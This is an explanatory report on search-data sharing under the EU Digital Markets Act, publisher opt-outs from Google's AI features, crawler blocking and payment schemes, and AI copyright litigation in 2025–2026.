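4. It links a maximum of three searches by the same user, and only if they are closely related, such as a misspelled query and the correction the user clicked.

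The third step uses k-anonymity with *k* set to 1,000, which means that each person shares the same visible details with at least 999 others. The Commission expects 95% of users to be in groups of at least 29,000.

Suppose only twelve people in the world type "freeze lentil soup coconut milk" in 13 months. The query fails under Google's first scheme, which requires 30 people to type the same text. Under the new rules, the number of people who typed the whole phrase doesn't matter. The query passes because it is short and far more than 50 people have used each of its five words in some query. If one of the twelve searches in English on a phone in Dublin, and at least 1,000 other people also search in English on phones there that day, the recipient gets the record with its region. If the searcher adds a friend's surname that hardly anyone else has searched for, Google deletes the whole record.

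This change preserves much more of the data because 80–90% of distinct queries over 13 months are each entered by only one user. The Commission calculated that its test for rare terms removes 10–20% of unique queries, compared with 90–100% under Google's test. Even with a threshold of 100 users per term, the Commission's test would still remove only 10–20%.

The method still has drawbacks for both privacy and usefulness. Google pointed out that a combination of common words can identify someone even if no single word is rare. The length limit may also remove the detailed questions that people now type as they would to a chatbot. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy research centre at Georgetown University, asked in its *Comments on the Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026) why the Commission had not set the limit higher to keep more of these questions. It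 also noted that if the software missed someone's personal details during a burst of searches about them, those details could stay on the approved list for five years.

Contracts are meant to deal with the remaining risk. Recipients must keep the data in a separate, secure environment and delete it after 13 months. They may not combine it with other data, try to identify users or pass it on. Before releasing a model trained on the data, they must check that it does not reproduce records in a way that could expose someone. An independent auditor must approve a recipient's safeguards before it receives any data, check them within six months and then audit them every year.

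### Better search, but no training of general-purpose models

Recipients may use the data to build an index, understand queries, rank results and improve grounding. They may not use it to train general-purpose AI models, profile consumers or systematically copy Google's results. For example, a chatbot's developer could use the data to train a ranking model that chooses the most useful pages for a question about a new tax rule, but not to train the general-purpose model that reads those pages and writes the answer.

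The distinction may be hard to apply in some cases. Developers often use the general-purpose model itself to decide what to search for, and want it to write better queries. The Commission's safeguards for trained models mention "chatbot models", but a footnote to the decision excludes the general-purpose language model underneath a chatbot. A developer that wanted to fine-tune its main model to search better would probably need further guidance.

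For frontier AI, the order's main effect is therefore to give existing models better information. It will not help a company that cannot build a capable model to pre-train one. But the ban may not hold developers back much in pre-training, since the US court found that Google itself had decided against pre-training its base Gemini models on search logs. The ban's effect on post-training is harder to judge, because a developer might learn a lot from how people rephrase a failed search.

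According to PPC Land, the Commission found that Google's chatbots are better at finding web content than ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's Vibe because of data from Google Search. The US court, using evidence up to 2025, had found that the Gemini app had no distinct advantage over other chatbots in factual accuracy. These findings could both be right, since a model can receive better pages and still give answers that are no more accurate overall. If so, search data alone would probably not make a chatbot's answers much better.

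The data is also useful only to companies with the infrastructure to use it. *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says* (Rijo, 2026) notes that Bing and DuckDuckGo already have this infrastructure, while the smaller European search engines Ecosia and Qwant would have to build it. A chatbot developer that buys all its search results from another company is in a similar position. It can't just look up answers in the dataset, because Google may forbid recipients from serving results directly from it. Smaller developers might benefit indirectly if recipients use the data to improve the search results they sell.

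The order also does not give competitors more users. Critics made the same point about the US remedies. The Knight-Georgetown Institute called the draft measures an important first step, but doubted that data sharing alone would do much to increase competition in search.

### The dispute over privacy and security

Google's main legal objection is that data must be anonymous before it leaves Google, and that a recipient's contractual promise cannot make identifiable data anonymous. Recipients are search engines with records of many of the same users, so they could compare the two datasets, and neither Google nor the Commission could reliably detect this. The Commission answers that the technical steps must first reduce the risk of identification to a low level, and that contracts and audits then make the remaining risk insignificant.

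In its comments on an April draft, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities, supported combining technical and contractual protection. Its chair, Talus (2026), told the Commission that contracts can add to technical protection here because a binding decision imposes them. The board wanted the Commission to make clear that contracts would not be enough on their own. It also stressed that its comments were not a general endorsement, and that the same measures might not be enough in other cases. The Commission therefore does not have the board's approval for the final thresholds.

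The board and the Commission also agree on whose data Google must anonymize. Article 6(11) protects the person who types a query, not the people it mentions. Google can share a search for the footballer Kylian Mbappé with his name included, as long as nobody can tell who made the search. Ordinary privacy law still protects Mbappé, and recipients of the data must comply with it. Google's first scheme tried to remove all personal data from queries, which is partly why it deleted so many of them.

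Google also argued that the method did not work in practice. In April it told journalists that its security team had linked searches in the Commission's draft to named people in less than two hours, including some searches that revealed sensitive details such as pregnancy. The Commission replied that Google had used 10 to 15 engineers, outside experts and large amounts of computing power, without the security controls that recipients must have. It also said that Google had selected the worst cases.

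The Commission considered the risk too high if an attacker had a significant chance of finding a chosen person's searches or of identifying who made a randomly chosen search, or could identify large numbers of people with fairly simple methods. It judged that none of Google's examples showed any of these risks. This reasonably answers the claim that the whole dataset was insecure, but it is less reassuring for the few people whose searches Google did identify.

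In tests for the Commission, two outside experts used a language model to group searches that might have come from the same person, then reviewed the five most sensitive of 30,000 possible groups. Many of the model's groupings were wrong, and none of the correct ones directly identified anyone. In another test, where the attacker had to pick from 1,000 queries, the chance of correctly grouping queries on a similar topic was as low as 10%. For unrelated queries, which would reveal the most about a person, the results were close to random guessing.

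These results are encouraging, but the experts examined very few groups closely. Google criticized the tests for focusing on English and on searches from a single day. It also found an error in the report, which gave a 20% success rate for very similar queries in groups of 5,000, when the correct figure was about 50%. The Commission called this a clerical mistake that did not affect the findings. After the consultation, the Commission made the method stricter by raising the minimum group size to 1,000 users and limiting linked searches to three. Google's best-known attack was on the weaker draft, so it doesn't show much about how easily someone could break the final version.

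In May, Google proposed replacing each rare query with the most similar common one. This would hide unusual wording, but it could also change the query's meaning. In the Commission's example, "bus from dundrum to red cow" would become "dundrum to red cow", which omits that the person wanted a bus. The Commission calculated that, over 13 months, fewer than 10% of unique queries would keep their original wording.

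Google then asked the Commission to leave anonymization out of the decision, and suggested 60 days of work with a privacy panel followed by 30 days of independent testing. The Commission refused because the DMA gave it only six months to finish. The deadline was a drawback of using a specification decision, because an independent test before adoption could have settled some of the disagreement.

Outside opinions were not always independent either. Google contacted more than 60 organizations and people about the public consultation, and confirmed that it had paid several respondents. The Commission says it judged every response on its merits. The Knight-Georgetown Institute wanted independent experts to keep testing the method, since Google has an interest in stricter filters and recipients in looser ones. It also asked the Commission to state how much risk it would accept and to justify its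 thresholds. The final decision partly does this by defining the three tests. The Commission will review the measures every two years and can reopen them if new testing reveals a problem, but this is weaker than the continuous evaluation the institute proposed.

DuckDuckGo has a different concern about independence. According to Rijo, recipients face regular outside audits, but no outside auditor checks the costs and filters that Google reports. DuckDuckGo has an interest in stricter supervision of Google because it wants cheap, detailed data, but Google could make the data less useful by reporting high costs or deleting too much. The Commission can audit Google's costs, and Google must tell recipients every quarter what share of queries each filter removed. Whether this is enough depends on how closely the Commission checks Google's figures.

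Google warned that foreign governments could use their intelligence laws to obtain the data from recipients. The Commission responded by requiring Google to assess international transfers before approving an applicant. Google can also ask for an exemption if sharing with a particular company would threaten public security. These checks cannot prevent every leak, and each additional recipient is another place someone could steal the data from.

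### Deadlines and Google's court challenge

Google had until the end of August 2026 to publish a page explaining how to apply and to send its application form to the Commission for review. It had published the page by 31 August, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google European Search Dataset Licensing Program Details* (2026).

In September, Google had to provide template licences and submit cost estimates. It said it would send licence agreements to relevant applicants from 17 September. The final dataset was due in November, and *Google publishes the rules for licensing its European search data* (Fernandez, 2026) reported that Google planned to release all three types of test sample from 16 November. Google announced both dates in advance, so they do not show that it delivered on time. The final prices are due in January 2027, when sharing must begin.

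On 29 September Google challenged the order at the EU's General Court in Luxembourg and asked for interim measures to suspend it while the case continues. *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes the company's objection to sharing "people's private search history without sufficient anonymization". The Commission says that recipients will receive only separate searches and the short sequences that the fourth step allows, not anyone's search history.

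*Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (The News International, 2026) reports Google's claim that the order risked serious harm to the privacy of European users. That argument matters most for the interim request, because Google could not take the data back from competitors if it won the case later. A delay would also hurt competitors, who have waited since 2024 for data they can use. No ruling on the request had been reported by early December. A lawsuit does not automatically suspend a Commission decision, so the January start date stands unless the court intervenes.

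## Google's crawler and publishers' power to refuse AI use

The data-sharing orders in the United States and Europe cover what Google learns from people who search. Google also holds copies of the pages they search for. Publishers let its crawler, Googlebot, copy their pages because Google sends them readers. Google now uses the same copies to write AI answers, and a reader satisfied with the answer may never visit the publisher's site. Until June 2026, a publisher could keep its articles out of those answers only by giving up some or all of the benefit of appearing in ordinary search results.

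### How websites instruct crawlers

A publisher can use its site's robots.txt file to ask one crawler to stay away entirely and another to skip only a folder of subscriber articles. Compliant crawlers check the file first and follow the rules listed under their names. This works well if each crawler has a single purpose. A trade association argued, in evidence cited in *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), a decision by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, that OpenAI and Microsoft run separate crawlers, so a site can allow one use and refuse another. Googlebot gathers pages for both ordinary results and AI answers in Google Search, so a rule that blocks it blocks both.

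Training and grounding need different controls. Google told the CMA that it could not feasibly remove content it had already used to train its search models. Grounding draws on a page only when someone asks a question, so a refusal can take effect within days.

A publisher can refuse training with Google-Extended, a name it lists in robots.txt even though no separate crawler uses that name. Googlebot still fetches the pages, but Google leaves them out of training for future Gemini models. AI answers in Search come under a different setting, which Google began testing in June 2026 in Search Console, its dashboard for website owners. As PPC Land explains, no single control covers everything:

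| Control | What it stops | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Google-Extended | Training of future Gemini models; grounding in the Gemini app and in Vertex AI, Google's cloud service | AI answers in Google Search; ordinary results |
| Search Console setting | Links and grounding in AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features of Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles | Model training; ordinary rankings |
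| "Noindex" tag | Any appearance in Google Search | Model training, which needs Google-Extended |

Before the new setting, the closest thing to an opt-out was a set of tags that limit how much of a page Google may preview. The tags also apply to AI Overviews, according to Google's *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features*. But they shorten the preview in ordinary results too, which gives readers less reason to click.

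### What refusal costs a publisher

Suppose that without AI Overviews, a gardening site would get 100,000 visits a month from Google and 20,000 from elsewhere. It earns £20 in advertising for every 1,000 visits. Half of those Google visits would come from searches that now show an AI Overview, which cuts clicks on those searches by 40%. Of the clicks that remain, 1,000 come from links inside the overviews.

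| Situation | Visits from Google | All visits | Monthly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI Overviews | 100,000 | 120,000 | £2,400 |
| The site allows AI use | 80,000 | 100,000 | £2,000 |
| The site blocks Googlebot | 0 | 20,000 | £400 |
| The site alone uses the 2026 opt-out | 79,000 | 99,000 | £1,980 |
| All similar sites opt out, and Google shows no overview | 100,000 | 120,000 | £2,400 |

The site loses £400 a month by allowing AI use and would lose £2,000 by blocking Googlebot, so it allows AI use. The new opt-out removes most of the penalty for refusing, but it doesn't bring the lost readers back. Google can still answer a question about pruning roses from other gardening sites, and the overview still appears above the link. The site would gain only if many others opted out too, and each of them has the same reason to wait. A newspaper with an exclusive story is in a stronger position,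 because Google may have no good substitute for its article.

### How many clicks AI summaries take

The 40% in the example comes from the best available evidence, a randomized experiment that Agarwal and Sen describe in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026). According to their account in ProMarket, they recruited more than 1,000 people to install a browser extension in early 2026 and tracked their searches for two weeks. The extension randomly either left Google Search unchanged or removed AI Overviews before the user saw them. Because the assignment was random, a difference in clicks between the groups is unlikely to come from who the people were or what they searched for.

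In an experiment reported by Agarwal (2026), clicks on unpaid results fell by 39.8% when a Google AI Overview appeared, and searches that ended without any click rose by 34.5%. Clicks on advertisements and how often people searched did not change, so publishers lost visits but Google's advertisers did not. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) adds that users did not report being more satisfied when they saw the overviews.

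The study's 1,065 participants all used Chrome on desktop computers, according to PPC Land, and people may behave differently on phones. The study also measured clicks on all websites together, so it can't show what happened to any one publisher.

A publisher's total loss should be smaller than 40%, because many searches show no overview. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* cites a survey of premium publishers whose visits from Google fell by a median of 10% over eight weeks in mid-2025, compared with a year earlier. Losing 40% of a quarter of their visits would produce a 10% decline, but the survey doesn't show how much of the decline AI Overviews caused.

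Links inside the overviews make up for little of the loss. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used a month of browsing data from 900 US adults and found that people clicked a cited source in only about 1% of visits to AI Overviews. Some sites may still benefit. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) contrasts its findings for Wikipedia with a positive effect on Reddit, which AI Overviews cite often and which has a data-sharing agreement with Google.

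Google maintains in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* that its AI features make people more satisfied and lead them to search more often, and that it keeps adding prominent links. The experiment found neither greater satisfaction nor more frequent searching. It may have been too small to detect the slight rise in US searches that followed the launch of AI Overviews, but such a rise would not make up for a 40% fall in clicks.

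### Google's advantage over other developers

The gardening site loses little revenue if it blocks the crawler of a chatbot developer that sends it few readers, so it can refuse access or ask for payment. It can't bargain with Google in the same way, because Google supplies most of its readers. Google can therefore get new articles for free, while a competitor has to license them or do without, even if its model is just as good.

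The shared crawler gives Google more of an advantage in grounding answers about recent events than in pre-training a frontier model, because publishers could already use Google-Extended to refuse training without losing their place in search. However, Google-Extended did not cover the fine-tuning of models inside Search until the UK regulator intervened.

### Who may train on YouTube videos

On YouTube, Google controls the site as well as the crawler. People who upload videos cannot edit YouTube's robots.txt file or opt out of the terms that let Google train AI on their work for free and bar its rivals from doing the same. A filmmaker who objects can only stop uploading, and would then lose the YouTube audience.

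According to the European Commission's *Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google*, Google may be breaking the law by imposing unfair terms on video creators and by giving itself privileged access that puts rival developers at a disadvantage. The Commission has not yet decided either point.

Requiring Google to open YouTube to rivals on the same terms could make things worse for creators, because more companies would train on their work without paying them. Letting creators refuse all AI training would end Google's special access, but its rivals would gain no videos. Letting each creator decide which developers may use a video, and at what price, would address both Google's advantage and the lack of payment to creators, though it would be hard to run for millions of small channels.

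It is also unclear how much the rule has held rivals back. Developers' public summaries of their training data do not name the websites they crawled, so outsiders cannot tell what video those developers found elsewhere.

### The US refusal and the EU investigation

In the US search case, Mehta refused in September 2025 to order a publisher opt-out because it had no connection to the default deals and he considered it too regulatory for a court order. He did not decide whether Google's treatment of publishers was lawful, so it could still be challenged in a separate case. The refusal stands while the appeals continue.

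The European Commission opened a case directly on this practice on 9 December 2025, as Sinico reported in *EU opens antitrust inquiry over Google's AI search summaries* (2025). Besides the YouTube terms, it is examining whether Google uses publishers' content in AI Overviews and AI Mode without appropriate payment, and without letting them refuse unless they give up appearing in Google Search. To win, the Commission must show that Google abused a dominant position. It has no legal deadline and had announced no decision by early December 2026.

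### The UK order and Google's opt-out

The UK could act faster because its regulator, the CMA, did not need to prove that Google had broken the law. In October 2025 the CMA gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which allows it to impose proportionate rules on Google's conduct. It proposed rules for publishers in January 2026. Google replied that it was exploring an opt-out, but warned against "breaking Search" with a fragmented or confusing experience. PPC Land reported that in February a Google executive called the opt-out a huge engineering challenge.

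The CMA imposed the final order on 3 June 2026. Under it, Google must:

- let publishers withhold their content from training, fine-tuning and grounding, both inside and outside Search
- not lower a site's ordinary ranking because it opts out
- not obtain the withheld content by another route, such as paying someone else to crawl the site
- show publishers how often their content appears in AI answers and how often people click on it
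- credit sources clearly and accurately, and give users a clear way to reach them

The order protects publishers anywhere in the world, but only for AI answers that Google shows to users in the UK. It also addresses the risk that Google might punish a publisher in another country for opting out in the UK. The CMA's companion order, *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), followed on 17 June. It requires Google to rank objectively and without discrimination, including within AI features.

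Google announced its Search Console setting on the same day as the publisher order. Google first offered it to some website owners in the UK and promised to extend it worldwide after testing. By August, site owners in the United States had reported seeing it, according to the marketing agency Herdl. Every site is included by default, so a publisher that never notices the setting has in effect agreed to AI use.

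Google also launched reports on AI features, described in its *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026). At launch, these counted impressions (how often a page appeared) but not clicks. A publisher needs both to work out whether it would lose readers by opting out. The CMA expects Google to supply click figures and to label visits that come from AI answers, so that publishers can check whether those visitors stay, subscribe or buy anything.

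Most of the order took effect on 3 December 2026. Google has until 3 March 2027 to let publishers exclude individual pages. A newspaper could then keep its investigations out of AI answers and leave its weather pages in.

### Google's objections and publishers' doubts

Google argued that page-level controls would force it to crawl sites constantly, which would burden both Google and the sites. The CMA saw no evidence of this and noted that Google already offers similar controls for other purposes. Google also opposed letting publishers choose separately about training and grounding outside Search, because they could then accept the traffic that grounding brings while refusing the training that makes the product possible. The CMA did not require Google to offer separate choices.

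A broader objection was that the rules would restrict Google more heavily than its AI rivals. They would, but only Google runs a search engine that publishers can't realistically leave. The objection would be stronger if chatbots came to supply a large share of publishers' readers.

Many publishers wanted Google to use separate crawlers for search and AI. The CMA thought this would work about as well as better controls but cost more. Googlebot made about half of all web crawls in May 2025, so a second crawler on that scale would add a small burden to a huge number of sites. The regulator would also still have to check what Google did with the pages internally. But separate crawlers would at least let a publisher see in its own server records which crawler had visited. With a setting in Google's dashboard, the publisher has to rely on Google and the CMA.

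Publishers also pointed to a gap in the ban on getting content by other routes. Google may still use open datasets, even if they contain articles whose publishers have opted out. The CMA reasoned that anyone can use such datasets, so they give Google no special advantage. This makes sense as competition policy, but it means that opting out does not fully prevent Google from using a publisher's articles.

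The largest doubt is whether publishers can realistically opt out. Some told the CMA that they cannot because AI Overviews are now so prominent, and asked for rules on payment. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (2026) argued that the draft rules did not address the causes of Google's market power. The CMA expects the opt-out to strengthen publishers' position in negotiations, and says it will bring forward further measures if they still do not get a fair exchange. The gardening example suggests that publishers' bargaining position depends on how many of them opt out and how easily Google can replace them.

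### The Commission's questionnaire and the French complaints

In July 2026 the European Commission sent publishers a questionnaire, due by 28 August, asking whether they would use Google's opt-out and what would influence their decision. It also asked about Google's plan, announced in May, to combine AI Overviews and AI Mode into one AI search. Reuters' *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026) reports that the publishers' answers could determine the outcome of the EU case. Stanciuc argues in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use* (2026) that publishers who opt out risk disappearing from the part of the page that users increasingly see first.

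Google launched its AI answers in France on 22 July. In August, Apig, an alliance of news publishers, complained to France's competition authority. Apig wants the authority to make Google honour its 2022 commitments on paying French publishers, according to Euronews' *Google AI summaries* (2026). Stanciuc reports in *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay* (2026) that the publishers' model is a July decision requiring Meta to draw up a payment plan and return to negotiations. Google had no immediate comment.

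When the Commission opened its investigation, national authorities lost the power to apply EU competition rules to the same practices. Apig may avoid that restriction by asking the French authority to enforce the 2022 commitments. Enforcement would also address payment directly, which an opt-out does not.

On 29 October, five other French groups announced a complaint to the European Commission. They represent magazines, specialist titles, independent news sites, online services and digital marketing businesses. Their public statement gives no traffic figures, as Rijo notes in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (2026), so outsiders cannot yet judge how much the French launch harmed them. The complaint adds French evidence to the existing EU investigation, which could end in binding changes or a fine of up to 10% of Google's worldwide annual revenue.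 Neither the Commission nor the French authority had announced a decision on the complaints by early December.

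## Websites and copyright owners as gatekeepers of training data

Organizations outside the AI industry have some say over who trains on what data. A website can block an AI developer's crawlers or charge for access, and a copyright owner can sue. This power often depends more on controlling access to text than on owning it. Most publishers would lose too many readers if they shut out Google, but they lose few by refusing other AI developers.

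### Reddit's licences and lawsuits

In early 2024, Reddit began selling AI developers access to two decades of conversations in which people answer each other's questions in ordinary language. Google agreed to pay a reported $60 million a year, and OpenAI signed a deal that May. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Reddit valued its data contracts at $203 million in total over two to three years.

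Reddit's users hold the copyright in their posts, as Masnick (2026) points out in *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*, so Reddit does not own most of what it sells and relies on its control of the site. In mid-2024 it changed its robots.txt file to turn away crawlers whose operators had no agreement with it, and new Reddit posts stopped appearing in Bing while Google continued to show them.

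In June 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic for scraping posts to train Claude. Reddit made five claims under state law, including breach of contract and trespass, and none for copyright infringement, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*. Anthropic argued that the dispute was really about copying and moved it to a federal court. In March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson sent it back to California's courts, because Reddit's complaint was that Anthropic had broken the site's terms, burdened its servers and ignored its users' privacy choices.

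Her order decides only where the case will be heard. But the difference between contract and copyright claims matters to every website with terms of service, because fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission, is a defence against a copyright claim but not against a claim for breach of contract. If Reddit wins, a site might be able to forbid training that copyright law allows. Anthropic has yet to answer the claims in full, and its lawyer described the contract as Reddit's allegation rather than a fact.

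In its second lawsuit, filed in October 2025, Reddit (2025) accused Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, and three scraping businesses of collecting Reddit posts from Google's results pages instead of from Reddit. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), Perplexity allegedly used a tool from one of the scrapers, SerpApi, to get past Google's anti-bot system, SearchGuard, and stored the snippets in a database for grounding its answers. Reddit said it had published a test post that only Google's crawler could reach, and that Perplexity's answers contained the text within hours.

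Perplexity replied that Reddit could not hold it liable merely for buying scraped data (Bloomberg Law, *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims*, 2026). Oxylabs, one of the scrapers, argued that no company should claim public data that does not belong to it (Bloomberg, *Reddit Sues Perplexity, Others Over Alleged Data Scraping*).

On 31 July 2026 Judge Paul Engelmayer allowed Reddit's main claims to proceed under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which bans bypassing technology that controls access to copyrighted works. He accepted that SearchGuard is such a technology, according to MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026). He dismissed the state-law claims and a claim about tools that enable copying. The law is still unsettled, because another judge dismissed Google's DMCA suit over scraped search results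 that same month, but allowed Google to refile it.

Reddit's licences helped its case. According to the legal blog internetcases, the court gave weight to Reddit's allegation that they authorized partners such as Google to protect the data. Google may therefore get more than the posts it pays for, since its bot protection also stops competitors from collecting them from its results pages. Masnick sees such lawsuits as attempts to put toll booths on the open web. This fairly describes what Reddit wants, but Reddit also pays for the servers that scrapers use, and a site has to be able to refuse scrapers in order to sell access.

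### How Cloudflare blocks and charges crawlers

Few websites are large enough to bargain as Reddit does. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects about a fifth of the world's websites, offers smaller ones a way to block AI crawlers or charge them for access. Page requests go through Cloudflare's servers before reaching the site, so Cloudflare can block even crawlers that ignore robots.txt. In July 2025 it began blocking AI crawlers by default on newly registered sites, though owners can choose to allow them.

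On the same day it launched a private test of a payment system called Pay Per Crawl:

1. A crawler asks for a page and proves who operates it with a cryptographic signature.
2. If the site charges that crawler, Cloudflare sends back a price and the web's long-neglected error code 402, "Payment Required".
3. The crawler either repeats the request and agrees to the price, or goes without the page.
4. Cloudflare delivers the page, bills the crawler's operator and passes the money to the site.

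The owner sets one price per page for the whole site and can let chosen crawlers in for free. Small prices add up at the scale of pre-training. If a page holds 1,000 tokens, ten trillion tokens fill ten billion pages, which would cost $10 million at a tenth of a cent per page and $100 million at one cent. Grounding is cheaper because the developer pays only for the pages it needs for a particular question.

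Blocking works only on crawlers that Cloudflare can recognize. In August 2025 the company tested Perplexity by creating new websites that no search engine had indexed and whose robots.txt files barred all bots. Perplexity described the sites' contents when Cloudflare asked about them. Cloudflare concluded that Perplexity was sending undeclared crawlers disguised as an ordinary browser. Perplexity denied this and said that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's. Cloudflare sells protection against such crawlers, so it had an interest in the result, but the test was simple enough for others to repeat. Cloudflare also can't keep a site out of Google's AI answers by blocking Google's crawler without removing the site from search results, because Google uses the same crawler for both.

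This arrangement also gives Cloudflare some power, because the company decides which bots count as AI crawlers and its default settings apply to many website owners who may never look at them.

### How much of the web is closed to AI crawlers

*Consent in Crisis* (2024), the best-known measurement of these restrictions, is now mainly of historical interest. Longpre and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers who trace the origins of AI training data, examined about 14,000 web domains that supply C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three widely used public training sets. Their sample combined the domains that contributed the most text with 10,000 chosen at random. They used archived copies of each site's robots.txt file and terms of service to track how the restrictions changed from 2016 to April 2024.

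In one year, site owners used robots.txt to put off limits at least 5% of all the text in C4 and at least 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted 45% of the text, often in ways that contradicted the same site's robots.txt file. Owners blocked OpenAI's crawlers more often than those of lesser-known developers, so the early restrictions did not affect newcomers most.

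Blocking continued to spread, at least among news sites. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) found that the share of reputable news sites barring at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025. Only about 9% of misinformation sites did so. A developer that obeys robots.txt will therefore find unreliable news easier to collect than reliable news. These percentages aren't comparable with those from the earlier study, which measured the share of text rather than of sites.

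In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested whether excluding sites that had opted out makes models worse by training 1.5-billion-parameter models with and without those sites. General knowledge hardly declined, but performance fell in specialized fields such as biomedicine when they left out the major publishers. This suggests that no ordinary website can hold back a general-purpose model by refusing access, but that a few publishers with hard-to-replace material might hold back a specialized one. Larger models could respond differently, since they learn more rare facts.

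Restrictions also favour developers that started early. A company that crawled a site in 2020 may still have its copies, while a company that starts today has to ask permission or pay. Many site owners have also blocked Common Crawl's bot, and this particularly affects universities and small developers that can't afford to crawl the web themselves.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

Book authors have no server where they can block crawlers, so they have to rely on copyright. The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other writers sued Anthropic in 2024. Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from pirate websites, and later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them.

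In June 2025 Judge William Alsup treated these acts separately. He held that training Claude on the books was fair use because the model learned from them to produce something different, not to replace them. He also found scanning the printed books to be fair use, since Anthropic had paid for each copy and only changed its format. But he did not excuse the pirated copies Anthropic had downloaded to build a permanent library, so the company faced a trial over damages. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work a company deliberately infringes.

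Anthropic settled a copyright lawsuit over pirated books for $1.5 billion, the largest known US copyright settlement. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that the settlement pays about $3,000 per book for more than 482,000 books, and that authors and publishers had claimed about 91% of them. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026 and rejected arguments that the sum was too small, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026).

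The settlement compensates copyright owners for past piracy. It is not payment for a training licence, and it gives Anthropic no permission to use their future books. If Anthropic had bought one copy of each of the 482,000 books for $20, it would have spent less than $10 million, plus the cost of scanning. Under Alsup's ruling, it could then have trained on all of them, and authors who objected could not have stopped it.

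Bartz therefore gave authors a lot of money but little control. It also left open whether a model infringes copyright when its answers copy a book's text, because the authors did not claim that Claude's answers had done so.

### Courts and copyright in late 2026

No US appeals court reviewed Alsup's reasoning before the settlement, and other judges don't have to follow it. Two days after his ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case, but only because the authors who sued had presented too little evidence of harm to their sales. He thought training without permission would often be unlawful, since a model could flood the market with competing books.

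The first appeals ruling on AI training, on 29 September 2026, reached the opposite conclusion. The start-up Ross Intelligence had built an AI tool for finding legal opinions and trained it with headnotes, short summaries of points of law, from Thomson Reuters' research service Westlaw. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that this was not fair use, because Ross used the headnotes for a purpose very similar to Thomson Reuters' own and aimed to compete directly with it.

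The Ross case is a clear example of a data owner keeping a competitor out. According to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model*, Thomson Reuters had refused Ross a licence, and Ross then obtained the material through another company, LegalEase. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, notes that Ross closed its service in 2021, five years before it lost the appeal, and blamed the cost of the lawsuit. The lawsuit would have removed Ross from the market even if Ross had eventually won. Thomson Reuters argued that Ross already had the court opinions themselves and could have built its product without the headnotes. If so, the refusal made the work slower and more expensive but not impossible.

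Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) lists several differences from the cases against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI: Ross's tool did not generate text, the headnotes were not very creative, and the two products competed directly. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), written on behalf of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, takes the opposite view. The differences probably protect a developer that trains on novels to build a general assistant, but offer less protection to one that trains on a legal database and then sells legal research.

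A robots.txt file gives a website little protection under the DMCA. In December 2025, Stein (2025) dismissed part of the publisher Ziff Davis's suit in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*. Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* (2025) describes this as the first ruling in an AI copyright case that ignoring robots.txt does not violate the ban on bypassing access controls. Together with the Perplexity decision, the ruling gives websites a reason to replace robots.txt requests with barriers such as logins and bot detection.

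European law gives owners more power to refuse. Its exception for text and data mining lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access, in order to analyse them by computer, unless the owner opts out (European Commission IP Helpdesk, 2026). The EU's Court of Justice is considering how the exception applies to AI in a case that the Hungarian publisher Like Company brought against Google. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave the court a non-binding opinion on 3 November 2026.

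Szpunar advised the judges not to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He nevertheless said that the exception generally covers training, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). Cornelißen's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) reports that developers must, however, have lawful access to works and may not gather them from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites. Szpunar and Alsup thus took similar positions on piracy under different laws.

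Szpunar was stricter about grounding. In his view, a chatbot is allowed to repeat the facts in an article, because publishers do not own the news. But it may infringe their rights if the developer got around a paywall to reach the article, or if the answer follows the article's wording so closely that the reader no longer needs the original. For example, Gemini could tell a user that a factory will close in March and cut 300 jobs, but it could not safely reproduce most of the reporter's account. The developer is responsible if such copying is inherent in its business model or if the developer has not taken credible steps to prevent it.

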